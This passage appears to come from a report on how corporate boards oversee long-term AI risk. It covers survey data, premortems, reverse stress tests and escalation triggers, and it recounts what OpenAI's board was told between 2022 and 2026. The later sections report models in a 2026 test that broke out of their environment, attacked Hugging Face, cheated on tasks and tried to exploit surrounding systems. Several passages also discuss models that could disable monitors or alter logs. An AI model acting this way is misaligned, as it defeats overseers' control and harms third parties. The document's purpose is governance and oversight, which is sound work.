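The third premise, that the board keeps listening, is the weakest, and a company has to make it true deliberately. The advocate needs direct access to directors, without an executive choosing which questions they see. A board could let the advocate put one item on the agenda of every safety committee meeting and discuss it with no executives present. Limiting the advocate to one item forces them to prioritize and spares busy directors a long list of hypothetical disasters.

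Moore had no protection from dismissal. To provide it, the committee could appoint the advocate for a fixed term of perhaps three years, set the pay itself and keep for itself the power to end the appointment early. A fixed term also makes it easier to replace an advocate with poor judgment whom nobody dares to dismiss. The advocate's pay should not depend on launches or the share price. Colleagues could still avoid the advocate, so directors should ask now and then whether anyone has refused to share information.

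An advocate needs technical help to test a concern. One or two engineers, with enough computing power for small tests and access to unreleased models, could find out whether a model can alter its logs. They would cost a frontier developer very little. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, but a company that already trusts hundreds of researchers with these models can probably trust the advocate and two engineers as well.

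Finally, the board should answer every question in writing. The reply should state what directors will do and by when if they accept the concern, or why they reject it and what evidence would change their minds. Directors are safer if the record shows that they answered the warning, though lawyers may object to keeping one. Written reasons also give the advocate something to test, which can improve next year's question.

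## Making long-term risk a regular item for the board

Even a well-placed internal advocate needs a board that makes time to discuss long-term risk. Most boards don't discuss AI at every meeting, and when it comes up, they usually talk about how the company can profit from it.

### How often boards discuss AI

In late 2025, the consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, a network for directors, asked 772 directors and senior executives around the world to what extent their board was integrating AI into its oversight agenda. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) reports that 26% said AI was a regular topic at every meeting. The share was 55% in technology, media and telecommunications and 33% in financial services. Protiviti notes that some respondents may have considered only the full board, not its committees.

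The share was 63% at companies reporting high returns from AI and 13% at those reporting low returns. Protiviti takes this as a reason to discuss AI more often, but companies whose AI projects are going well also have more to discuss.

A 2025 Deloitte survey, *Governance of AI* by Marks, Abrash and Probst, gives a lower figure, with 17% of respondents' boards discussing AI at every meeting and 19% only once a year. Another 31% did not have AI on the agenda at all, down from 45% in the previous survey. Deloitte included every form of AI, so a bank's discussion of its fraud-detection software would count.

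The National Association of Corporate Directors asked 211 respondents which AI oversight activities their boards had performed. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports that more than 62% said their boards had set aside agenda time for AI, though a single discussion would be enough to count. Only 23% said their boards had assessed how AI might disrupt the company.

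More companies are also disclosing that their boards oversee AI, but most still don't. Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, found that 48% of the large companies EY examined mentioned AI when describing how their boards oversee risk, up from 16% a year earlier. Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025) describes the sample as 80 Fortune 100 companies with filings up to July 31, 2025. Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some of the others may oversee it without disclosing it.

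Many boards also lack knowledge of AI. In Deloitte's survey, 66% of respondents said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 23% of 130 executives considered their board highly fluent in AI. These were governance, sustainability and citizenship executives (Morrison, *AI Governance*, 2026), so the figure does not show how directors rate themselves. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialized expertise very important in their next director, while 81% said the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

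These surveys barely cover long-term AI risk. PwC asked directors which AI risks most concerned them and let them choose up to three. The top answers were cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property (69%), large investments without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI's output (35%). Protiviti suggests that boards ask whether the company is preparing for future developments in AI, but by preparing it means adapting those developments to the business. None of the figures measures how often directors discuss losing control of a model, and most of the companies surveyed use AI but don't build frontier models.

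Directors want to look further ahead. Jaeger's *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (2026) reports that boards expect keeping pace with AI and other new technologies to be their biggest challenge. NACD's *Risk Oversight* (2026) adds that directors want risk reports to include more about emerging trends.

### Why one briefing is not enough

A small yearly risk is easy to put off at any single meeting. Suppose a company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. For a board that meets seven times a year, the chance of a disaster before the next meeting is about 1 in 700. Over ten years, it is:

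1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Now suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion, and a single payment of $50 million would halve the yearly risk. The safeguard would prevent an average of about $7 million in harm before the next meeting, so a busy board might postpone it. Over ten years, it would prevent about $470 million. A board that considers only the time until its next meeting could postpone the safeguard at each of its seven meetings a year and never buy it.

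The 9.6% figure assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a year without a disaster is no evidence about the next. The 1% could instead reflect a 10% chance that the models are dangerous enough to cause a disaster one year in ten and a 90% chance that they are harmless. The ten-year risk would then be about 6.5%. But the risk may also grow as models improve. If the annual risk starts at 1% and doubles each year, the total risk over five years is about 28%.

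An annual briefing would be a poor way to follow a risk that changes this fast. Directors may also ask a good question at the briefing and never get an answer, because nobody has to follow up. Sandlin and colleagues think even quarterly discussions may be too infrequent for AI and suggest monthly or fortnightly reports in some cases. More reports won't help much if they leave out the bad news. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (Maciejko, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clueless board" that leaves AI to the chief technology officer and receives "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter".

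Boards can get more out of a regular item if they use it to work through specific failures. Four methods from other fields help with this.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method, which a board could use before approving a new model:

1. The chair asks everyone to imagine that it is a year later and the model has caused a disaster.
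2. Directors and the staff who worked on the plan each spend a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure.
3. Each person in turn reads out one new reason, until there are none left.
4. The group picks the most serious reasons, and management returns with changes to the plan.
5. The board checks the list again as the project proceeds.

People who would hesitate to criticize the plan can speak more freely, because finding faults is now the task.

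The evidence usually cited for premortems is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. The study counted reasons and did not test whether they were correct, though popular accounts often report a 30% improvement in identifying the correct reasons.

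*The premortem* describes the academic literature on the method as thin. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. Lower confidence is useful if they were overconfident, but it doesn't by itself improve a plan.

Premortems can also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Executives at an AI company might likewise blame an imagined disaster on a reckless rival. The chair could require everyone to give one of the company's own decisions as their first reason.

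### The structured what-if technique

Safety engineers in the chemical industry developed the structured what-if technique as a faster alternative to examining a plant one component at a time. A facilitator takes a group through a system using a prepared list of prompts. To study how staff use an unreleased model, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. The facilitator defines what the group will examine, such as everything the model can do on the company's own computers.
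2. Engineers describe how the system works, what has gone wrong before and which safeguards exist.
3. The facilitator goes through the prompts, which might include lost access, missing people, wrong timing and failed monitoring. The group turns each into questions, such as "What if the monitor stops recording for six hours?"
4. For each question, the group records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, and decides whether those safeguards are enough.
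5. If they are not, someone takes responsibility for a fix, with a deadline.

This could take a full day and needs people who know the system well. Directors could join for the last hour, hear about the worst gaps and ask which ones management does not intend to fix. A premortem depends on what participants think of, whereas the prompts make the group consider parts of the system that nobody was worried about. But a facilitator who knows little about AI may choose poor prompts, and a new kind of danger may fit none of them.

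### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test at a bank starts with an event, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and estimates the losses. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works backward to what could cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring reverse stress tests of many banks and insurers after the 2007–2008 crisis. The regulator was interested in when a business stops being viable, which can happen before it runs out of money if depositors and trading partners lose confidence.

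A frontier developer could start with the statement "A copy of our model is running outside the company and we cannot shut it down." Staff would then list what must have happened first. For example, the model or a thief would have had to get access to the model's files, send them to an outside computer, and avoid detection until the transfer finished.

Suppose a separate safeguard guards against each step and has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all three depend on the same login system, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone breaks into it and disables them together. The total chance is then:

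0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The disaster is now about 21 times as likely, although each safeguard looks almost as good as before when tested alone. Directors don't need to understand the login system to ask whether one fault could defeat several safeguards.

Companies can defeat the purpose of a reverse stress test by choosing a cause so far-fetched that nobody has to act on it. To prevent this, a board can ask for the most likely route to the disaster and a second route that begins with an ordinary staff mistake.

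### Crisis rehearsals

The first three methods are used to find weaknesses in a plan or a system, while a rehearsal tests whether people can act together when something goes wrong. The usual form is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator gives participants news in stages and makes them decide before they know everything. Directors might first hear that a model has reached an outside computer, then that the chief executive is on a flight, and an hour later that a journalist has the story. Afterwards, they discuss who lacked information or authority and agree on what to change.

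Companies run these exercises mostly for cyberattacks, and usually without directors. Niemann found that 58% of the large companies in EY's sample reported exercises or other tests of their response to cyberattacks, up from 3% in 2019. But Cooper and Morrison report in *Board Practices* that the full board took part in scenario planning or tabletop exercises at fewer than 10% of companies, and that a director or committee took part and reported back at fewer than 10%. Their respondents came from 76 public and 17 private companies in late 2025.

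Existing crisis plans also leave out some familiar problems. In the same survey, 28% of the largest public companies had faced major litigation in the past three years, but only 9% covered it in their plans. If companies don't plan for crises they have already been through, they probably prepare even less for ones that have never happened.

Directors seem willing to do more. Corporate Board Member's *How Boards Are Rethinking Risk, Data And AI* reports that 84% of more than 200 public company directors said their boards had changed their approach to scenario planning over the past five years, considering a wider range of scenarios and spending more time on them. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company whose directors rehearsed a lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The exercise revealed gaps in the company's processes and ways the board could strengthen its oversight. Finding a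 gap this way costs less than finding it in a real lawsuit, though this is only one example, chosen because it went well.

### Karnofsky's proposal to AI companies

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director who later joined Anthropic, proposed that AI companies work out in advance how they would handle high-stakes situations. For example, they might discuss when they would stop training more powerful models. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed the family's financial interest in both companies.

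Karnofsky also wanted companies to practice on hard decisions they already face, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough, and to prepare employees and investors for choices that would reduce profits. He thought long-term commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail. But executives can drop a nonbinding promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. A company could instead agree on a default that applies until the board decides otherwise, leaving directors free to respond to new facts.

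There is some evidence that companies have taken up the idea of rehearsing crises. In its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to prepare for a pause in training, a theft of its models and severe failures of its safeguards, and to run exercises for them. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether directors took part or what the exercises changed. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing in 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to stop the tests, a decision of the kind a company could have rehearsed.

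### A worked question

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkspur has a board that meets seven times a year. An internal advocate asks the directors, "What if our next model could do most of our researchers' work within six months?"

To test how well the model can do its researchers' work, Larkspur's testers collect 200 tasks that the researchers recently finished and keep them out of the model's training. Graders judge the results without knowing whether a person or the model did the work. The testers weight each task by the hours a person needed, so that success on many short tasks can't hide failure on a few long ones. The current model scores 30%.

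Larkspur also has some teams work without the model for a month and compares their progress with that of other teams. Asking researchers how much the model helps would be easier but less reliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

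A high score matters because of what it would do to the pace of research. Suppose the new model can do 80% of the work ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The time a project takes falls to this fraction of what it was:

0.20 + 0.80 / 10 = 0.28

Research planned for the next six months would take about seven weeks, roughly the time between two Larkspur board meetings. If the model could do only half the work, it would take about 14 weeks. These estimates exclude time spent waiting for computers to run experiments, so the research could take longer.

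**Who must tell the board, and how fast?** The warning has to come early enough for directors to use it. Larkspur considers a score of 80% the danger level, and expects to need three months to repeat the tests, bring in an external assessor and put limits in place. The model's score has been rising by 10 percentage points a month, so the trigger should be:

80 − (10 × 3) = 50%

If the score starts rising by 20 points a month, the trigger has to fall to 20%, which the current model has already passed. Larkspur therefore recalculates the trigger every quarter. Because progress can also come in jumps, it adds a second trigger for any model that scores at least 15 points higher than the previous one.

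When either trigger is met, the head of testing tells the chief executive and the chair of the board safety committee that same day, in a single message. The committee receives the original results within three days, and the full board meets within ten.

The board decides whether the model may work on its successors, and how much of that work people must approve. Management still chooses the experiments, designs the tests and assigns the staff. If the directors decided only on releases, the model could transform the company's research before the board had any say in it.

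To estimate what delay would cost, Larkspur's staff compare three choices for the first three months, assuming that a disaster would do $1 trillion in harm.

| Choice | Cost to Larkspur | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted research use | None | 1.00% | $10.0 billion |
| People approve every change to the next model | $200 million | 0.92% | $9.2 billion |
| No research use | $600 million | 0.90% | $9.0 billion |

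Requiring approval prevents $800 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. Stopping research use altogether prevents another $200 million of harm but costs another $400 million, so on these figures the board should require approval. But nobody could estimate the probabilities this precisely, and a complete stop would be the better choice if it reduced the risk to 0.85%. Directors should therefore ask how much more a complete stop would reduce the risk, and whether a rival is close enough to make the cost estimates realistic.

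**What must Larkspur settle now?** Some preparations would take too long once the trigger is met:

- The board adopts a default. If the score reaches 50%, people must approve every change to the next model until the directors decide otherwise.
- The company signs a contract with an external assessor that covers unreleased models.
- Managers keep enough experienced researchers to check the model's work, even if it seems able to replace them.
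- The committee names a deputy who can act if its chair is unreachable.
- The chief executive tells major investors that the company may limit a profitable use of its models.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers such as Larkspur to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Larkspur could also send the full assessments to its directors at the same time.

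### A year's calendar

Larkspur's board could spend 45 minutes on long-term risk at each of its seven meetings. For the first 30 minutes, directors review the latest measurements, unanswered questions from last time and one new what-if question. Executives then leave for the last 15 minutes, and directors ask the head of testing or an external assessor what is missing from the board papers. The table shows the additional work at each meeting.

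| Month | Additional work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| January | Choose the year's what-if questions and approve the escalation triggers | 1 hour |
| March | Hold a premortem on the most important planned model | 1 hour |
| May | Review the gaps that staff found with the structured what-if technique | 1 hour |
| June | None | None |
| September | Discuss a reverse stress test prepared by staff | 2 hours |
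| October | Rehearse a crisis | 4 hours |
| December | Check what the company changed as a result | 1 hour |

The whole program takes about 15 hours a year, or roughly two of the 20 to 40 days that directors typically spend on board work. Preparation would take more time, mostly for staff. Companies that signed the White House accord could begin at the committee meetings they aim to hold by the end of January 2027.

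A calendar can't help with events that happen between meetings. For those, the board needs escalation triggers, which are events or measurements, fixed in advance, that oblige management to inform it. Maciejko and colleagues propose attaching such rules to a few quarterly indicators. A board would hear, for example, if the company used AI for a purpose the directors had ruled out. Their framework is for companies that use AI, so a frontier developer would need to add triggers about its own models:

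| Event | Who reports it | Deadline | Until the board decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its test environment or disables its monitor | Head of security | Same day | The test stops |
| A model's abilities pass a set level | Head of testing | Same day | The agreed limits on its use apply |
| The chief executive rejects a safety recommendation | The person who made it | Before the decision takes effect | The decision waits for up to three days |
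| Staff skip a promised test | Internal audit | One week | The company does not release the model |

The measures in the last column protect the company while directors find out what happened, so a slow board doesn't make the company less safe. The chief executive is never the one who reports the event, but should be told at the same time as the board.

Triggers can produce false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly signals danger 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Calling the full board only after a second, independent test confirms the result would cut that to about 3%. But if each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, both would detect it only 81% of the time. Larkspur could tell the committee chair after the first positive result and the full board after the second, so one director would know about a possible danger even if the second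 test missed it.

### Will it become a ritual?

A board can do all of this without changing any decision. Directors might hear the same presentation every January and rehearse a crisis whose outcome they already know. Maciejko and colleagues quote Nora Denzel, a director of the chipmaker AMD, who uses the term "vibe governance" for policies and training that reassure a board without evidence that they work.

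The December review is meant to catch this. If a method has not led to a new test, a new safeguard or a changed plan in two years, the board should replace it or have someone else run it. The rehearsal's facilitator could also keep the scenario secret and include a real fault that engineers have found. Directors who fear a lawsuit may want to keep few notes, but they still need a record of who promised to do what. No one appears to have shown that boards with such a routine prevent more disasters. The case for it is that it requires few resources and that people easily put off dealing with a small risk.

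### Does it crowd out present harms?

People harmed by AI today have a strong claim on directors' attention. A chatbot may encourage someone to harm themselves, or criminals may use a model to defraud thousands of people. Such harms are already happening, and directors can often see who is affected. A board that spent its time on imagined disasters while ignoring users' complaints would have its priorities wrong.

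Limiting long-term risk to a fixed amount of board time also leaves time for other subjects. Some of the work helps with both long-term risks and present harms, because a company that quickly hears about a model evading its monitor is better placed to hear about one that gives dangerous advice. The two compete more for staff and computing power than for board time, since engineers preparing a reverse stress test can't spend those days fixing a problem that already hurts users. The board should therefore compare requests for both when it approves the budget, so that it doesn't fund the more dramatic one by default.

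### Does it turn directors into managers?

Executives can reasonably object to a board that wants to discuss every odd test result. Directors who receive fortnightly reports and choose which tests to run would soon be doing the executives' jobs, with less knowledge and time. They would also find it harder to criticize decisions they had helped to make.

At Larkspur, directors set the danger level, the default and the deadlines, and management does everything else. Triggers can reduce the board's interference in management, because directors who trust them don't need to read every report for signs of trouble. But executives can't set the terms alone, because that would be what Sandlin and colleagues call "circular governance", in which the people being overseen decide how oversight works. An external assessor can help the board judge whether management's proposed trigger is too high.

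Directors should probably accept some loss of independence from management on a few decisions, such as letting a model improve its successors, because criticizing a decision afterwards will do little good if the company can't reverse it.

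## What OpenAI's board was told about risk, 2022 to 2026

The public knows much more about what OpenAI's board was told than about what other frontier developers' boards were told, because OpenAI's disputes keep becoming public. Former directors have given interviews, insiders have testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and the company published a long technical report after a test went wrong. This difference in public evidence can't show whether other developers' directors are better or worse informed than OpenAI's.

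### What directors say they did not hear

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left it in November 2023. On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she gave several examples of information that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had withheld from directors or got wrong:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI.
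- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research preview" of a model from a family it already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to attract much attention. Altman could honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. OpenAI said his ownership of the fund was a temporary arrangement from which he earned nothing, and he gave up control of it in 2024. Even if both explanations are right, the directors heard only what management considered important, and management badly underestimated ChatGPT.

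According to *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Sam Altman by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors were considering three controversial additions to the unreleased GPT-4 in late 2022. Altman told them that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Directors found out when an employee told one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the test during the meeting.

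In both incidents, management did not give the board a full and accurate account. Directors learned the truth in one case because Toner doubted a plain statement and asked for the documents, and in the other because an employee met a director in person and was willing to speak. A report sent directly from the review panel to the board would not have depended on a director's doubts or an employee coming forward. Altman may have misunderstood what the panel had approved, and the minutes that might show what he said are not public.

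### What executives told directors in private

By October 2023, according to Toner, two executives had described a toxic atmosphere at the company to directors, said they could not trust Altman, and supplied screenshots and documents. The executives had not felt comfortable sharing this before.

Ilya Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress the discussion.

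The memo also dealt with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, needed a safety review. According to Hagey, Altman had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department considered one unnecessary. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

Sutskever testified that Murati had supplied most of his screenshots, and that he had accepted some of her claims without checking them with the people involved. The directors had two senior witnesses, but much of what Sutskever reported came from Murati, so his account gave less independent confirmation of hers than it seemed to.

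Murati later told staff that she had never approached the board about Altman, but that individual directors had asked for her opinion and she had given them criticism he already knew about. Her account fits the experiment in which people reluctant to volunteer bad news gave it readily when asked. If the directors had asked sooner, they might have had months to investigate instead of weeks.

Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but held back until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Any director who shared his doubts during that year could easily have taken his silence for support for Altman.

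Charles Duhigg reported in *The New Yorker* in December 2023 that Altman had spoken to directors individually about replacing Toner, after she co-wrote a paper that he thought criticized OpenAI. When the directors compared these conversations, some felt that he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. A person familiar with Altman's side told Duhigg that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

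### The dismissal and what undid it

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever changed his mind and joined the employees. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

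The directors used the strongest formal power a board has, dismissing the chief executive, and no court overturned their decision. The dismissal did not last because OpenAI could not operate without its staff and needed Microsoft's computers. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he learned of it. Their fear was reasonable, but the secrecy meant that employees heard a serious accusation with no evidence. The directors could instead have hired an outside law firm to check the memo's claims, and required the safety review panel to report to them directly in the meantime. An investigation would have taken weeks and might have alerted Altman, but it would also have given the directors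 findings to show employees and investors, and perhaps reasons to change their own minds.

### What the outside review found

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review his dismissal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI said in a March 2024 summary that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former directors, who had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the firm also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

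Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, published their account in *The Economist*. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, cited the review in rejecting that account. They added that after six months of nearly daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

The review's finding and Toner's complaint can be reconciled. The former directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman because they thought a particular model was dangerous. Toner complained that she could not rely on what he told the board, including about safety reviews. That is a safety problem for part-time directors even if every current model is harmless, because they would have no dependable way to learn about a harmful one.

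The review is better evidence than either side's interviews, since WilmerHale saw documents that the public has not. But the new board commissioned it after Altman had returned. OpenAI also published only a summary, so readers can't tell whether WilmerHale examined the disputed statement about GPT-4's approvals, or what it concluded if it did.

### Security warnings before 2026

Management did tell the board about at least one serious security failure. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. Executives told staff and directors in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

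In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security could not keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had shared the memo with some directors after a security incident, and that this had angered the company's leaders. The human resources department gave him a formal warning.

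OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that his security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

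His memo reached the directors, but no public record shows what they did about it or whether they asked why he had received a warning. Colleagues who heard his account, accurate or not, would have had reason to hesitate before writing to a director.

### When directors heard about the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a much larger test of OpenAI's reporting, because several groups of employees saw signs of trouble beforehand. The table shows who is known to have received each warning.

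| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn that OpenAI is not monitoring its tests properly | Top executives |
| June 27 | Responders connect suspicious activity to a test and advise that it need not stop | Response staff |
| July 5 | Responders open a security incident after a server fails | Response staff |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity | Security staff |
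| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its models may have attacked Hugging Face | Executives, at some point during the response |
| July 24 | A spokesperson says the board's safety committee is overseeing the review | The committee |

The two employees' warning is known only from reporting by *The New York Times*, whose reporters had seen the emails. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of the article. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

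Nothing in that passage suggests that the warning went beyond the executives. If the employees had used the confidential channel that California's SB 53 requires, and their jobs qualified them to use it, the directors should have received their report within a quarter. The employees may not have known about the channel, or may have thought top executives were the right people to tell.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly when its directors first heard about the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that teams across the company reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. It also says that the Safety and Security Committee provides independent board-level oversight, and that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance processes. These statements don't establish what the committee saw or when.

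The earliest public sign of the committee's involvement is a spokesperson's statement of July 24, quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), that the committee was overseeing the review. Responders had decided 27 days earlier that the test could continue. The directors may have heard before July 24. If management told the company's own board, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, should have heard too, because he attends its meetings as an observer.

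Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If OpenAI had been required to tell the committee on the same day whenever a model seemed to be escaping its test environment, the directors would probably have heard on June 27, two weeks before the models first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They might still have let the test continue, since the staff who understood it best thought that was safe, but they would have had time to ask for a second opinion.

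Later in July, OpenAI took much stronger measures. It blocked the test on July 20, had reportedly shut down all work using the affected family of models by July 23, and stopped training the model mainly responsible on July 25. The technical report attributes these steps to OpenAI as a whole, so the committee may have ordered them, approved them or only heard about them afterwards.

The model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for public release, and only a small number of staff used it for research. Halting a release would therefore not have prevented the attack.

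### How the incident changed OpenAI's monitoring

Some evidence of the danger was already in OpenAI's records, but no one had noticed it. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning that its models produce as they work. It found that cheating on tasks and attempts to exploit the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training that led up to the incident. The company had already been monitoring models' reasoning, but mostly when staff used them for coding, not in research tests. Because no one had measured the trend before this review, executives could not have been hiding it from the board.

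OpenAI also had trouble classifying what it found. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to strategies nobody intended to solve difficult tasks. A board that hears only about a security breach might ask for stronger passwords and better isolation without asking why the models tried to get out.

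OpenAI now uses automatic monitors to alert staff to suspicious behavior. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. But people had already noticed suspicious activity two weeks before and decided not to stop the test, so pausing by default may matter more than the earlier alert.

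The company also plans escalation triggers based on how severe an incident is, and clearer rules about who can stop a test. In its outline of the plan, it covers which behavior staff must report and which teams respond, but doesn't mention telling directors. OpenAI could keep directors informed with almost no extra work by sending the most serious alerts to the committee's chair. The chair would receive some false alarms, though far fewer than the staff do.

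By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of a model that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This gives management better information to pass on to the board, though the board may not see it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how the models had behaved, which gave directors a source of information other than management. But their agreement with OpenAI limited the work to the models' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Redwood Research states that the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. Almost all of the data they analyzed came from July 7 to 13, after staff had twice decided how to respond to earlier warnings.

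A narrow investigation can finish quickly, and the public learned about the models' behavior within weeks. But the most important question for directors was why employees let the tests continue after seeing signs of danger. Directors had to rely on OpenAI's own account to answer it, unless the committee commissioned separate, undisclosed work. OpenAI also hired outside lawyers and security firms, and directors may have seen their advice.

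The attack also changes the directors' legal position. Before July, they could perhaps say that they had received no warning about escaping models. The attack was a red flag as plain as the first Boeing crash, so a court would look closely at what the directors asked for afterwards.

### What happened to the preparedness team

In August 2026, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether the company still had a team for assessing catastrophic risk. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarized that report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

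They disagree less about how the work is organized. Senior staff in different teams are responsible for separate subjects. The spokesperson listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and said the people leading this work all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

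A board should care more about who combines the findings than about what the team is called. Specialists who sit with the engineers in their field may spot problems sooner. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test and resulted from models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody intended, so a specialist in either cybersecurity or model behavior could have seen only half of the problem. Directors may lose nothing if Jain's office combines the specialists' findings and reports to the committee. If each specialist reports on only one subject, directors will have to notice the connections themselves.

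OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee approved the change or knew about it in advance. The 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee require safety measures, which could include keeping a central team. There is no public sign that the committee considered requiring one.

### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

The next dispute came from people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) lists Wang as a program manager on the safety team.

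OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details.

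The three gave their own versions:

- Korbak said that the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
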